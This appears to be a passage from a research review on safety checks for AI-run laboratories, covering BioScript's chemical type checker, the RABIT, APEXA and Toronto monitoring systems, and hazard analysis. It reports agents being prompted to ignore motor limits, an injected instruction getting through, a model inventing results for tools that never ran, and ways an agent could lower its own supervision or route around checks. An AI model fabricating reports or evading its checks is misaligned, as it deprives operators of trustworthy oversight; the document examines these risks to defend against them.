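A kernel that checks commands one at a time may not detect a problem until halfway through an experiment, when the vessel already holds a half-finished reaction and stopping may be dangerous. Checking the whole program before it starts has a practical advantage, because rejecting it then means losing only the plan.

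### Chemicals as types

Programming languages attach a type, such as "number" or "text", to each value. A type checker reads a program without running it and rejects a line that, for example, divides a number by a piece of text. Programmers call this static checking.

Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to chemistry with BioScript, a programming language for laboratories-on-a-chip, which are small devices that move droplets across a grid of electrodes. Its instructions read like a recipe, with lines such as "mix water with blood for 10s".

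The types come from two US agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which sorted about 9,800 chemicals into 68 reactivity groups. Chemicals in the same group, such as carboxylic acids, have similar structures and typically react in similar ways, according to NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets*. A substance can belong to several groups, so its type in BioScript is a set of groups, called a union type.

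The agencies rate combinations as compatible, caution or incompatible. Ott and colleagues used these ratings to build a table with a cell for every pair of groups. To fill a cell, their program combined every chemical in one group with every chemical in the other. If any combination was incompatible, the program marked the whole cell as a hazard. Otherwise it listed the groups of any reaction products, along with the two original groups, because some of each ingredient usually remains unreacted. The table took 31 minutes to compute, and every later check reuses it.

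A checker with these types would reject the ARChemist recipe if sodium metal replaced the table salt, because very active metals and water are incompatible.

### The mixing rule

A program may mix two substances if it still has both of them and no group of the first is incompatible with any group of the second. The mixture has every group the table lists for those pairs of groups, and the program can't use the two ingredients again.

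In symbols, let A be the groups of x₁, B the groups of x₂, and X the set of substances still available. Let R(a, b) be the table's cell for groups a and b, which is undefined if the cell is a hazard. The instruction "x := mix x₁ with x₂ for t" passes if:

- x₁ ∈ X and x₂ ∈ X
- R(a, b) is defined for every a ∈ A and every b ∈ B
- t is a number

Afterwards, x has the type ⋃ R(a, b), taken over all those pairs, and X becomes (X \ {x₁, x₂}) ∪ {x}.

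The change to X keeps a program from using the same liquid twice. If a program assigns droplet x to y and then to z, the checker rejects the second assignment because the first used up x. On a larger robot, the same rule would catch an attempt to draw from a vial that an earlier step emptied.

Ott and colleagues apply the rule to two programs they took from published routes to paracetamol, a common painkiller. The first mixes hydroxylamine hydrochloride with toluene and heats the mixture at 105 °C for 24 hours. The checker looks up every pair of groups, finds no hazard, and replaces the two ingredients with the mixture. Heating adds no condition about reactivity, so the program passes.

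The second program has three mixing steps:

| Step | Groups in the mixture include | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mix acetic acid with tetrahydrofuran | Carboxylic acids, ethers | Accepted |
| Add water | Carboxylic acids, ethers, water | Accepted |
| Add acetonitrile | (none, because the check fails) | Rejected: acetonitrile and water |

Ott and colleagues' reason is that water and acetonitrile create hydrogen cyanide, a poisonous gas. The water was added one step earlier, and the program's last line refers only to "step_2". A check of only the names on that line would find nothing wrong, but the union type still includes the water.

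### What soundness means

Ott and colleagues proved that the type system is sound. Their mathematical model of a running program has no rule for carrying out an unsafe mix or for using a substance that is gone. A program that reaches such a step is "stuck". Soundness means that an accepted program never gets stuck, and the proof has two parts:

- **Progress:** an accepted program has either finished or can take another step.
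- **Preservation:** after that step, the rest of the program would still pass the check.

This is the same induction as in the proof for the example bench, with "the rest of the program passes the check" as the invariant. It covers every branch and any number of repetitions. One of the BioScript programs copies DNA by repeatedly heating a droplet, and adds more liquid if a sensor shows that too much has evaporated. The type checker examines the branch that adds liquid, even though a test run might never reach it.

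The proof assumes that the table is correct. If two chemicals react dangerously, the table must mark the combination of their groups as hazardous, and no proof tool can establish from the program that it does.

Chemists don't have to write the types themselves. The compiler turns the program into logical constraints and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Ott and colleagues also proved that this method is complete, meaning it finds suitable types whenever they exist. But some harmless experiments have no types that satisfy the typing rules, so the compiler still rejects them.

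### Five accidents and a dozen safe procedures

To test the checker, the team wrote five real accidents as BioScript programs:

- Nitric acid mixed with tetrachloroethylene, a solvent
- Nitric acid mixed with methanol
- Potassium hydride mixed with diaminopropane
- Calcium hypochlorite mixed with dichlor, both of them swimming-pool chemicals
- Hydrogen peroxide mixed with sulfuric acid, and then with acetone

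The checker rejected all five. The team labels the swimming-pool accident "mustard gas", but this must be a mistake because mustard gas contains sulfur and neither chemical does. Chlorine is a more likely product, and the rejection was still correct.

The checker also accepted every procedure that the team knew to be safe, including the DNA program, a glucose test and several drug tests. The paper's text puts the number of these procedures at 14, but its results table lists 13, and the table in the shorter version by Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2021) lists 12. Solving the constraints took 1.6 seconds on average and 4.2 seconds at most, so a planner could have every draft checked.

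The evaluation was small. The accidents involved combinations that the agencies' ratings already cover, so the rejections show that the checker applies the table correctly, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar hazard. The team also didn't measure how often the checker rejects ordinary chemistry.

### Why harmless experiments fail the check

The rejection of the paracetamol program was probably a false alarm. Chemists routinely mix acetonitrile and water. For example, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a Toronto laboratory that screened oxidants for a dye synthesis in small wells containing both. BioScript would reject those mixtures just because they contain both solvents.

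This happens because the checker over-approximates, considering everything that could be in the mixture, including much that isn't. If one group has 200 members and another has 100, a single dangerous combination out of 20,000 makes the checker reject all of them. A vessel that once held acid also keeps the acid type even after the program has added more than enough base to neutralise the acid, so the checker will never allow a cyanide salt into that vessel. Removing these precautions would let more experiments through, but the soundness proof would fail, because some real mixture might then contain a group missing from its type.

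A more precise checker could reduce the false alarms but not eliminate them for every possible program. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) extends a chemical programming language until it is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation given unlimited memory. No algorithm can decide for every program in such a language whether the program will ever reach a particular step. A checker that always gives an answer must therefore either accept some dangerous programs or reject some harmless ones, as BioScript's designers chose to do.

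Some chemists need to run hazardous reactions, so BioScript lets the user override the type system and run the program anyway. In an AI-run laboratory, the planner must not be able to use this override, just as it must not be able to edit a kernel's rules.

### What an accepted program can still do

BioScript's guarantee covers reactivity groups and nothing else. A program can pass and still cause harm in several ways:

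- **Quantity and rate.** A drop and a litre have the same type. So do the fast and slow catalyst additions in Safe-SDL's example.
- **Concentration.** Vinegar and pure acetic acid are both carboxylic acids.
- **Temperature.** Hydroxylamine salts can decompose violently if they get too hot. The accepted paracetamol program heats one for a day, and the checker ignores the temperature.
- **Mislabelled bottles.** The type belongs to the name in the program, whatever the bottle contains.
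- **Missing chemicals.** A laboratory that searches for new compounds will make substances that no agency has classified. Software can assign groups to them from their structure, but this is a prediction.
- **Three or more substances.** The agencies' method compares chemicals two at a time and does not predict the effect of a catalyst. It can still catch a dangerous mixture of three if two of them are already an incompatible pair.

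Some of these gaps come from the data's original purpose. According to NOAA's *About CAMEO Chemicals*, the database helps emergency responders and planners predict hazards such as explosions and toxic fumes. A firefighter at a spill needs a quick warning and rarely knows the concentrations.

Ott and colleagues suggest adding properties such as concentration and volume to the types, with each property divided into ranges such as low, medium and high. With three levels each of concentration and volume for every ingredient, the table would grow from 4,624 cells to almost 375,000. Computing that many is feasible, but the team notes that the available datasets don't report these properties.

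### Procedures written by an AI

BioScript predates the use of language models as laboratory planners. Much of the later work addresses a different task, translating written procedures into robot commands and finding mistakes in the process.

One target language is XDL, the chemical description language, which chemists developed for a synthesis robot called the Chemputer. An XDL file declares its vessels and reagents and then lists the steps in order, as *ReFF* (2024) describes. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a compiler then combines the file with a map of how the machine's parts connect and produces commands for that machine. A format checker can find a step that uses an undeclared reagent. XDL's simulation mode runs the procedure in software as a final check before the real run, but neither check proves that the chemistry is safe.

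Translation also introduces errors. The same review describes a model, trained on two million examples, that converts English procedures into standard actions. It reproduced the reference actions exactly for 61% of test sentences. Newer models probably do better, but a wrong action can still be valid code.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that simulates every block of commands before a liquid-handling robot may run it. The simulation starts from a copy of the system's live record of the robot's deck, so it includes what earlier blocks left in each well. It tracks volumes, pipette tips, shapes and elapsed time, and applies rules about incompatible chemicals.

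In one trial, an AI agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The code was valid, but the simulator rejected the move because the tips needed 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven tips.

In another trial, the simulation passed a procedure that failed on the robot. Each step should have halved the concentration of a dye, but for three of the four dyes it fell only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. The tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where the dense dye had settled, and carried too much of it forward. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the exact cause on video. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and improving the mixing brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99. The simulator tracks volumes but does not model how dye settles, so it could not have predicted the failure. All the trials used water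 and food colouring, so they did not test the rules about incompatible chemicals.

A simulation also follows only one path through a program. If the next step depends on a measurement, the simulator has to assume a value, whereas BioScript's type checker covers every branch. But simulation can check quantities and shapes, which BioScript's types leave out. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the model checker of the same name, also proposes simulating procedures before running them. It lists the typical faults in AI-written procedures as missing parameters, physically impossible steps and steps in the wrong order.

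A check made before the run cannot detect a blocked pipette tip. In a commentary on BioScript, Amin (2021) contrasts it with Puddle, a platform that relies on feedback during the run.

**Rules.** *BioProAgent* (2026) lets a language model propose procedures and applies two yes-or-no checks, one scientific and one physical. It chooses the procedure P with the highest score:

score(P) = probability(P) × K_s(P) × K_p(P)

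The probability comes from the language model, and each K is 1 if the procedure passes the check and 0 if it fails. A procedure that fails either check scores zero, however high its probability. An unsafe procedure can still pass both checks if the rules don't cover what makes it unsafe.

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports results for ProtoPilot, which writes biology procedures and converts them into robot code. The evaluation used 294 tasks, with gates that test whether the code is valid for the device. ProtoPilot's pass rate was 96.6% overall and 88.2% on Opentrons robots, a common make of liquid handler. OpenTrons-AI's pass rate on those robots was 32.4%.

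These figures measure how well ProtoPilot writes code, not how many dangerous programs the gates would stop, since a gate that let everything through would produce a pass rate of 100%. Measuring a gate requires testing it on programs with known faults.

**Language models as checkers.** Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, built a test set of this kind. They took sound biology procedures and planted one fault in each, for a total of 2,000 faulty procedures in four equal groups:

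- A wrong value or reagent, such as incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C
- A missing step
- Two steps that contradict each other, such as preparing one number of samples and later using reagents for another
- A vague instruction, such as "an appropriate amount of buffer"

Their system, LabCompiler, uses AI agents to find and repair such faults. It compares each repair with the original text to make sure that the sound parts are unchanged, and it stops after at most 12 rounds. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the system leaves that question for a person. The repaired procedure then becomes a sequence of standard actions, drawn from 26 types. Software checks the resulting robot code against the device's limits and simulates it if a simulator exists.

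Li and colleagues report that LabCompiler corrected errors better than leading language models did on their own. They call the repaired text a "verified protocol", meaning only that it passed the system's own validation. Most of the planted faults would ruin an experiment without endangering anyone. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that such faults still matter in an AI-run laboratory because a run that silently fails produces bad data, and the planner learns from it.

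None of these newer laboratory systems gives a guarantee comparable to BioScript's. *MolLean* (2026) brings checkable reasoning to claims about molecules, but not to laboratory procedures. The closest model for a planner that proves its own programs safe comes from ordinary software. In *MAGS* (2026), AI agents translate programs into a formal language and prove, for example, that the programs never read outside their allotted memory.

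An agent in such a scheme might make its proof easier by weakening the definition of "safe". MAGS prevents this by fixing the definitions first. People write a small logical foundation, agents extend it, and the result goes through an audit and a set of test programs. Every safe test program must pass and every unsafe one must fail before the system freezes the definitions and begins to verify new programs.

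A laboratory could do the same with BioScript's mixing rule and its table. The planner would submit each program with a proof, and a small checker would accept or reject it, so the laboratory would not have to trust the planner. If the planner submits an experiment in pieces, to see one result before choosing the next step, the checker also has to record the type of every vessel's contents between pieces. Otherwise it could accept an afternoon program that adds sodium to a vessel the morning's program filled with water.

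## What have command checks caught and missed in real laboratories?

Command checks have caught arms heading for closed doors, motor moves beyond their limits and requests to run the same sample twice, although some of these catches were on mock-ups or simulators. They have mostly missed things that the checker could not sense or that its rules left out, such as an empty gripper or a second robot arm. These checks are runtime monitors, programs that compare commands or measurements with a set of rules while the equipment runs, whereas BioScript's type checker reads a whole program before it starts. The evidence for the monitors comes from tests, not proofs.

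### A checker for a chemistry laboratory

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia uses a robot arm to carry vials between a hotplate, a centrifuge, a shaker, a syringe pump and a device that doses powder behind a motorised glass door. Researchers control the equipment with short Python scripts, and a single missing line can cause expensive damage, as when the glass door broke because a programmer forgot the command that opens it. Limits in each device's software don't prevent such accidents, because the door and the arm have no information about each other.

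In 2024, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, presented a checker that intercepts the commands from these scripts. For each command, RABIT goes through four steps:

1. It checks the command's preconditions against the recorded state of the devices. For example, a device's door must be open before the arm enters.
2. If the command moves an arm, it checks the whole path for collisions in a simulator. Without the simulator, it checks only that the destination is free.
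3. It works out what state the devices should be in afterwards, and lets the command run.
4. It reads the actual state from the devices and compares it with the expected one.

If any check fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user, although Wattoo and colleagues warn that stopping can be dangerous. The fourth step is valuable because it keeps testing whether the recorded state matches the real one, which a proof would assume. But it can only test the parts of the state that the devices report.

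The team drew the rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's scripts and conversations with its researchers. Eleven rules are general. Several of these match the interlocks on the example bench, such as never closing a door on an arm. Others cover containers. A heater or shaker may start only if it holds a container that isn't empty, and liquid may pass between two vessels only if neither has a stopper on. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab. Three of them set when a vial may go into the centrifuge, and the fourth allows liquid into a container only after solid. Another laboratory might need the opposite order.

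### Sixteen planted bugs

The team first broke each rule on purpose, and RABIT caught every violation. Each rule therefore works in at least one case, but the people who chose the cases knew the rules.

For a harder test, the researchers asked a collaborator to act as an inexperienced programmer and introduce errors into working scripts. The scripts ran on a testbed with two inexpensive robot arms and cardboard or toy versions of the laboratory's devices. The collaborator could change coordinates and delete or reorder commands, but could not move anything by hand.

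RABIT caught 8 of the 16 resulting bugs. It caught 12 after the team modified it, and 13 when it also used the simulator. The 12 included all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would only have wasted chemicals. RABIT gave no false alarms. A neighbouring laboratory had stopped using its safety sensors partly because of the risk of frequent false alarms.

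The first figure is the best guide to how RABIT would handle new mistakes, since the team made its changes after seeing which bugs RABIT had missed. With only 16 bugs, the true rate for similar mistakes could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading the results as a detection rate for other laboratories.

Without the simulator, RABIT added about 0.03 seconds to each command. The simulator added about 2 seconds, mainly because its graphical interface ran in a virtual machine. This more than doubled the time per command. The team considered this delay acceptable for testing and planned to bypass the interface in regular use.

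### Would a proof have prevented the misses?

Proving the checker correct would probably have prevented one of RABIT's four kinds of miss and part of another. The other two came from gaps in the description of the equipment, and a proof based on the same description would have had the same gaps.

In one test, two arms collided when the script sent the second to a point near the first, which was still above the rack where it had placed a vial. The arms came from different manufacturers and used different coordinate systems, and converting both to a shared system left an average error of 3 centimetres. RABIT had no rule relating the two arms' positions, so a proof that it enforced its rules would not have prevented the collision. The team's solution was to let only one arm move at a time while the other stays parked, with RABIT treating the parked arm as an obstacle. A model checker could verify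 this rule as easily as the door rules. The team's alternative, a virtual wall between the arms, lets both move at once but needs a margin that covers the largest position error, not just the average.

In the second miss, the collaborator lowered a height in the script from 0.10 to 0.08. With an empty gripper, the arm triggered an alarm, but when the gripper held a vial, the vial hit the platform first and broke. RABIT's description of the arm ended at the gripper, so a proof that the arm never touches the platform could have succeeded and the vial would still have broken. The team then added the size of held objects to the description.

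In the third miss, the collaborator deleted the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without one. Wattoo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a pressure sensor or camera. But RABIT's rules allow an arm to put down an object only if it is holding one, and the script's next command was to put the vial down. A checker that kept its own record of pick-up commands could have refused that command. Anyone trying to prove that the program enforces this rule would have had to work out where the value for "holding" comes from, and would probably have found the gap. Only a sensor, however, can detect that a vial has slipped out after the gripper closed.

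A skipped command was the miss that a proof would most likely have prevented. One of the arms could not compute a path to an impossible position, so it ignored the command without reporting an error. If that position was meant to steer the arm around an obstacle, the arm instead goes straight from the previous position to the next one and hits the obstacle. According to the published algorithm, the comparison in the fourth step should have raised an alarm because the arm had not moved. It didn't, so RABIT presumably did not compare the arm's position. An attempt to prove that every move ends with the arm at its destination or the experiment stopped would have failed, provided that the model allowed a device to ignore a command. When the team replayed the case with the simulator, RABIT detected the collision.

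### Between one command and the next

RABIT reads the state of the devices only after a command, so nothing in its loop watches the equipment while a script waits.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a gate that would also watch the equipment during such waits. The proposal comes from some of the same researchers as *Safe-SDL*. Before a command runs, the gate checks its format and whether the equipment is free. A monitor then checks rules in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for continuous measurements. Their example keeps the temperature T and the contact force F below their limits, and the arm's distance d from glassware above a minimum. The monitor combines the three into one safety margin:

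m = min{ (T_limit − T)/s_T, (F_limit − F)/s_F, (d − d_min)/s_d }

The constants s_T, s_F and s_d convert degrees, newtons and centimetres to a common scale. If the scaled margins are 1 for temperature, 0.6 for force and 0.5 for distance, then m is 0.5 and the distance needs attention first. If m falls below a set threshold, or if a reading is missing or out of date, the monitor blocks further commands and starts a safe response.

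Zhang and colleagues have built the software that routes commands and logs events, but they have yet to produce safety statistics or test the system on hardware. They specify that a test should measure how often the rules are broken, the share of dangerous actions that the gate stops, the share of harmless actions that it stops by mistake, and the time from a fault to a safe state. RABIT's small-scale evaluation covered the second and third of these.

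Monitoring also needs sensors that can detect the hazard. In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) equipped a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool with cameras and gas sensors to look for spills, broken glass and uncapped vials. One neural network detects whether a picture shows a hazard, and a second identifies what kind. If the hazard is serious, the robot waits until a person tells it to continue.

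Each sensor alone made mistakes. The first network was right in 92% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, and most of its errors involved small transparent objects or an uncapped vial at the far end of a rack. The gas sensor often missed isopropanol. Together, the sensors made no errors in 60 runs, half of which had a planted hazard. With only 30 hazards tested, the true miss rate could still be up to about 10%. The checks lengthened the three hazard-free tasks by 8%, 15% and 57%.

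This system can detect the dropped vial that RABIT's records would miss, but its decisions depend on learned components. In the published algorithm for driving between stations, the second network can also cancel an alarm, so the robot drives on despite a high gas reading if the network classifies the picture as harmless. Veeramani and colleagues wanted to avoid stopping the robot for spills outside its path, but vapour from a source outside the picture could also produce a high reading with a harmless picture.

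### Five checks at a synchrotron

The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces intense X-rays for experiments. It isn't an AI-run laboratory as a whole, but its staff have connected language models to some of its instruments. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe one such agent, which mainly analyses X-ray data but can also control motors. The motor commands go through EPICS, control software that many accelerators use. Before APEXA sends one, a program on the EPICS server checks five things:

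- The target position is within the motor's permitted range.
- The move does not violate a limit switch, which marks the end of the motor's travel.
- The move covers no more than half of that travel.
- The speed is within its bounds.
- A jog, in which the motor runs continuously, does not last too long.

The team wrote 50 scenarios meant to provoke a dangerous command, such as an instruction to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They ran each scenario with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 200 trials. No unsafe command got through with the five checks in place. When the team instead put the safety rules in the model's instructions, 15 unsafe commands got through, including at least one from each model. Nine were overly large moves, four had targets out of range, one came from an injected instruction and one moved several motors at once.

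The comparison is good evidence for putting limits in code, but it is weaker evidence about the checks themselves than the number 200 suggests. Written instructions alone prevented 185 of the violations, so the checks probably made the difference in only about 15 trials. The checks are deterministic, so trying the same command with a second model adds no information about them. The motors were simulated, so the test did not cover a faulty limit switch or a motor that overshoots.

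Tripathi and colleagues describe the result as true "by construction", because no motor command can skip the checks. This is complete mediation, and it holds only if the agent has no other route to EPICS. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the same synchrotron, recommends putting limits in the tools, the control library or the firmware, and never leaving them to the agent. It also recommends running the agent on a computer with direct access to the instruments, to keep the set-up simple. The two recommendations conflict if the agent can write and run its own code, because on such a computer it could send a command to a motor without using the tool that contains the checks. Limits in the motor controller's firmware would still apply.

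APEXA has a second safeguard, against reports of work that never happened. The service that connects the agent to the language model sometimes dropped a request to run a tool, without an error message. The model then described results, in one case with a table of measurements and file sizes for files that didn't exist. This resembles the arm that silently skipped a command, except that here the planner also made up the missing observation. If a response contains a tool request but no tool has run, APEXA withholds the answer and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing ran. An AI planner in a chemistry laboratory could need the same protection, for example if it reported neutralising an acid when the pump had never started.

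### A night without a researcher

Liu and colleagues, the Toronto group that screened oxidants for a dye synthesis, let an agent run the measurements on a real instrument. It combines liquid chromatography, which separates the substances in a sample, with mass spectrometry, which helps identify them by mass. People prepared the 28 samples, and the agent chose the measurement order, interpreted the results and decided which samples to repeat.

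Before it could start, a researcher had to approve a campaign, a set of limits on the samples, the measurement method, the injection volume and the number of injections. The researcher also had to switch on a separate control that let the agent act. Each request then went through a chain of checks:

1. Software on the agent's server compared the request with the approved limits and checked the emergency stop.
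2. A database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project, and created a record for the measurement.
3. A program on the instrument's computer reserved the instrument and checked the method against its own list of approved ones.
4. After submission, the software looked at the instrument's status to catch a failed start.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the checks refused or postponed 12 of them:

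| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent's server |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent's server |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The researcher had not yet let the agent act | 1 | Agent's server |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

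Most of these refusals prevented confusion or wasted measurements. Only one concerned the agent's authority, and none concerned a chemical hazard, which the checks don't look for. The agent never asked for an unapproved method, so the campaign did not test whether the checks would refuse one.

The agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results in that time. This shows that the system can work unattended, but it hardly tests the checks, because all 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the log. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. By design, it blocks new requests but lets a measurement already under way finish.

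People could also operate the instrument directly from the manufacturer's software. When the agent later tried to repeat a failed sample, the program on the instrument's computer refused because somebody was using that software. All of the agent's requests went through the checks, but commands from the manufacturer's software did not. This is reasonable for a measurement device, but for a heater or a gas valve, a proof would have to count the person at the manufacturer's software as a source of outside changes.

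### Who can change the limits?

About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. Liu and colleagues rightly report this as a weakness, even though the researcher had asked for the change and the campaign ended after 20 injections, within the old limit. Every command still went through the checks, but they were enforcing a different limit from the one in the approval.

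A small proof shows what went wrong. Let n be the number of injections so far, L the limit in the record, and A the number the researcher approved. The software permits an injection only if n < L, so every permitted injection preserves the invariant n ≤ L. Raising L also preserves it, so the proof still holds if somebody changes the limit to 3,000, but it doesn't guarantee that n ≤ A.

The approval was meant to guarantee n ≤ A, which follows from n ≤ L only if L ≤ A. After the change, L was 30 and A was still 20. The repair is to treat "set the limit to 30" as a command that the kernel permits only with a recorded approval for 30, and that updates L and A together. This makes L ≤ A part of the invariant.

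If the researcher lowers the limit to 10 after 15 injections, n ≤ A becomes false immediately, and no software can undo an injection. A better rule is that no injection may start unless n < A at that moment. The kernel then has to check again when each sample leaves the queue. Otherwise, all the runs in the Toronto instrument's queue, which holds up to 20, could go ahead under the old limit.

Complete mediation therefore has to cover configuration as well as commands. Configuration means every stored value that can change the kernel's decision, including some that don't look like safety settings. RABIT reads the position and type of each device from text files. A researcher needed about three hours to fill them in and another four to find the mistakes. One mistake was a minus sign in place of a plus sign in a location. An error like this can make a checker protect an empty spot on the bench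 and leave the real device unprotected. Wattoo and colleagues suggest stricter file formats, which could reject some wrong signs automatically.

Approval settings are also part of a system's configuration. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework for language-model agents that runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley. The framework writes out a complete plan before it acts, and an operator can approve, edit or reject each step. Analyses that only read data can run freely, but the facility's policy requires human approval for commands that change the accelerator's settings. Operators can change the approval mode during operation by typing a command such as "/approval:selective".

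A command that reduces the model's supervision is convenient, but the software must accept it only from an authorised person. If the software also acted on text the model had written or copied from a logbook, the model could reduce its own supervision. Du and colleagues describe a related risk with agents that have long-term memory. An agent's memory may contain last week's approval of an action, but it must not replace the authorisation record.

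The record also needs protection. Zhang and colleagues' log only adds entries in normal use, but they acknowledge that a user with administrator rights could still alter it. They call for stricter access controls and storage that reveals tampering. Otherwise, someone could raise a limit and add an approval for it afterwards.

### What a formal proof would add

For APEXA, a proof would extend the result from 50 scenarios to every possible motor command. The five checks compare a few numbers, so a solver such as Z3, which BioScript uses, could look for any combination of position, target and speed that gets past them. It might find cases that few testers would think of. In most programming languages, for example, the special value "not a number" makes every greater-than comparison false, so a check that refuses a target only if it exceeds the limit would let this value through.

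The proof would also require a more precise statement of what the checks should prevent. As Tripathi and colleagues describe them, the checks apply to one move of one motor at a time. An agent could cover 80% of the travel in two moves of 40%, and two motors could each stay within their limits and still drive a detector into a sample holder. Whether these cases are dangerous depends on the instrument, and an engineer would have to write a rule for them before anyone could prove that the checks enforce it.

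RABIT's door and container rules are close to the input of a model checker because they consist of states, preconditions and effects. If the model also included positions, it would show that an arm can hit an obstacle on the way to its destination, because RABIT checks only the destination when it runs without its simulator. Complete mediation, meaning that every command passes through the checks, would need separate evidence, since RABIT intercepts commands inside the Python scripts and a program that contacts a device directly would bypass it. Checking paths for collisions would need geometric bounds like those in SARA shield, including the position error of each arm.

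For the Toronto agent, a model checker could explore every order in which approvals, requests, queue changes and stops might occur. It would find the gap in the approval step only if the engineer had included direct changes to the record as possible steps. If the engineer had assumed that every change goes through the interface, the checker would miss the gap and produce a proof that the limit holds.

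Osprey has been used at the Advanced Light Source. Hellert and colleagues present this as a case study, which can show that the framework works in practice but not how reliably approval stops a bad command. A proof could establish that no command to change the accelerator runs without approval of that exact command. Because Osprey can save a plan and resume it after waiting for approval, the kernel would also need to recheck the plan's conditions just before each step.

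Zhang and colleagues could begin the proof before the hardware tests, because they have already written their safety rule as a formula and their control loop as pseudocode. Early in the proof, they would find an inconsistency between their text, which describes the monitor as running independently of the planner, and their pseudocode, which calls both in the same loop. As the pseudocode is written, the next safety check has to wait until the planner finishes.

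## How can the proof be right and the rules wrong?

A proof shows only that every run of a modelled bench satisfies a specification, and people write both the model and the specification and can get either wrong. The proof tool cannot check whether the specification expresses what the chemists wanted, or whether the real bench can do something the model leaves out. The heater's proof assumed that nothing in the vessel reacts, and BioScript's proof assumed a correct reactivity table. Mistakes in the model or specification are easy to overlook because the tool still reports success.

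### From a hazard to a formula

Engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the equipment part by part and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For the example bench's pump, the team would consider overfilling under "more flow" and solvent running back into the reagent bottle under "reverse flow". In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, the team instead asks of each command whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it at all, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.

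One hazard of the bench is that somebody nearby breathes in solvent vapour. A HAZOP team might apply the guide word "more" to the vapour in the room and find that it escapes when the pump runs with the door open. The team would write the rule "Keep the door closed while dosing", and an engineer would turn it into □(pump on ⇒ door closed). The example bench has had this formula from the beginning, and the proof of it is correct.

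But the rule doesn't prevent the hazard. Vapour stays in the enclosure after the pump stops, so the planner can send "stop pump" and, a second later, "open door". The kernel permits both commands, and the formula remains true while the vapour drifts out. The team made the mistake at the first step, when it wrote a rule about dosing for a hazard that comes from vapour.

STPA would be more likely to reveal this, because the team has to ask whether "open door" could come too early. The answer depends on how fast the ventilation clears the enclosure. Suppose the enclosure holds 0.5 cubic metres of air, the fan extracts 0.05 cubic metres a second, and the air mixes evenly. After t seconds, the concentration has fallen to e^(−0.1t) of its starting value. It reaches 1% after ln(100)/0.1 = 46 seconds. A better formula is therefore:

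□(door not closed ⇒ H≤46 pump off)

H≤46 means "throughout the last 46 seconds". This formula still relies on the fan running and on the vessel itself giving off little vapour. A gas sensor would measure the hazard more directly, but it would become part of the trusted computing base.

A rule can also be wrong because of its wording. "The pump runs only while the door is closed" and "The pump never runs while the door is open" are equivalent if the door can only be open or closed. If the model includes a third state, "moving", only the first rule forbids pumping while the door moves.

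| Step | What the team writes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Somebody breathes in solvent vapour | The team overlooks another source, such as an uncapped vial |
| Rule | Keep the door closed while dosing | Vapour remains after dosing ends |
| Formula | □(pump on ⇒ door closed) | The engineer writes "door not open" instead of "door closed" |
| Check | Refuse "open door" if the pump is on | The kernel goes by the last command, but the pump turns for two more seconds after "stop pump" |

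*A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) covers every step from hazard analysis to runtime monitoring for a farm robot. The robot treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light that can injure people's eyes. After a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and a risk analysis, the team wrote five requirements. For example, if the robot detects an untrained person in the middle of three zones, it must turn off the light and stop. A model checker confirmed within seconds that the modelled safety controller always responds within two time units. For the runtime monitors, the team used FRET, a tool in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate.

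All five requirements begin with the robot detecting a person. But the critical scenario in the team's risk analysis was the robot failing to detect somebody who enters the danger zone while the robot is changing rows. The proof about the controller doesn't cover this case. Adam and colleagues dealt with it separately, using a probabilistic model and tests of the neural network that recognises people. The network reached 94% accuracy, above the 70% the risk analysis required. Anyone who read only the proof could easily miss that the most serious hazard depends on the network.

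### Translating written rules automatically

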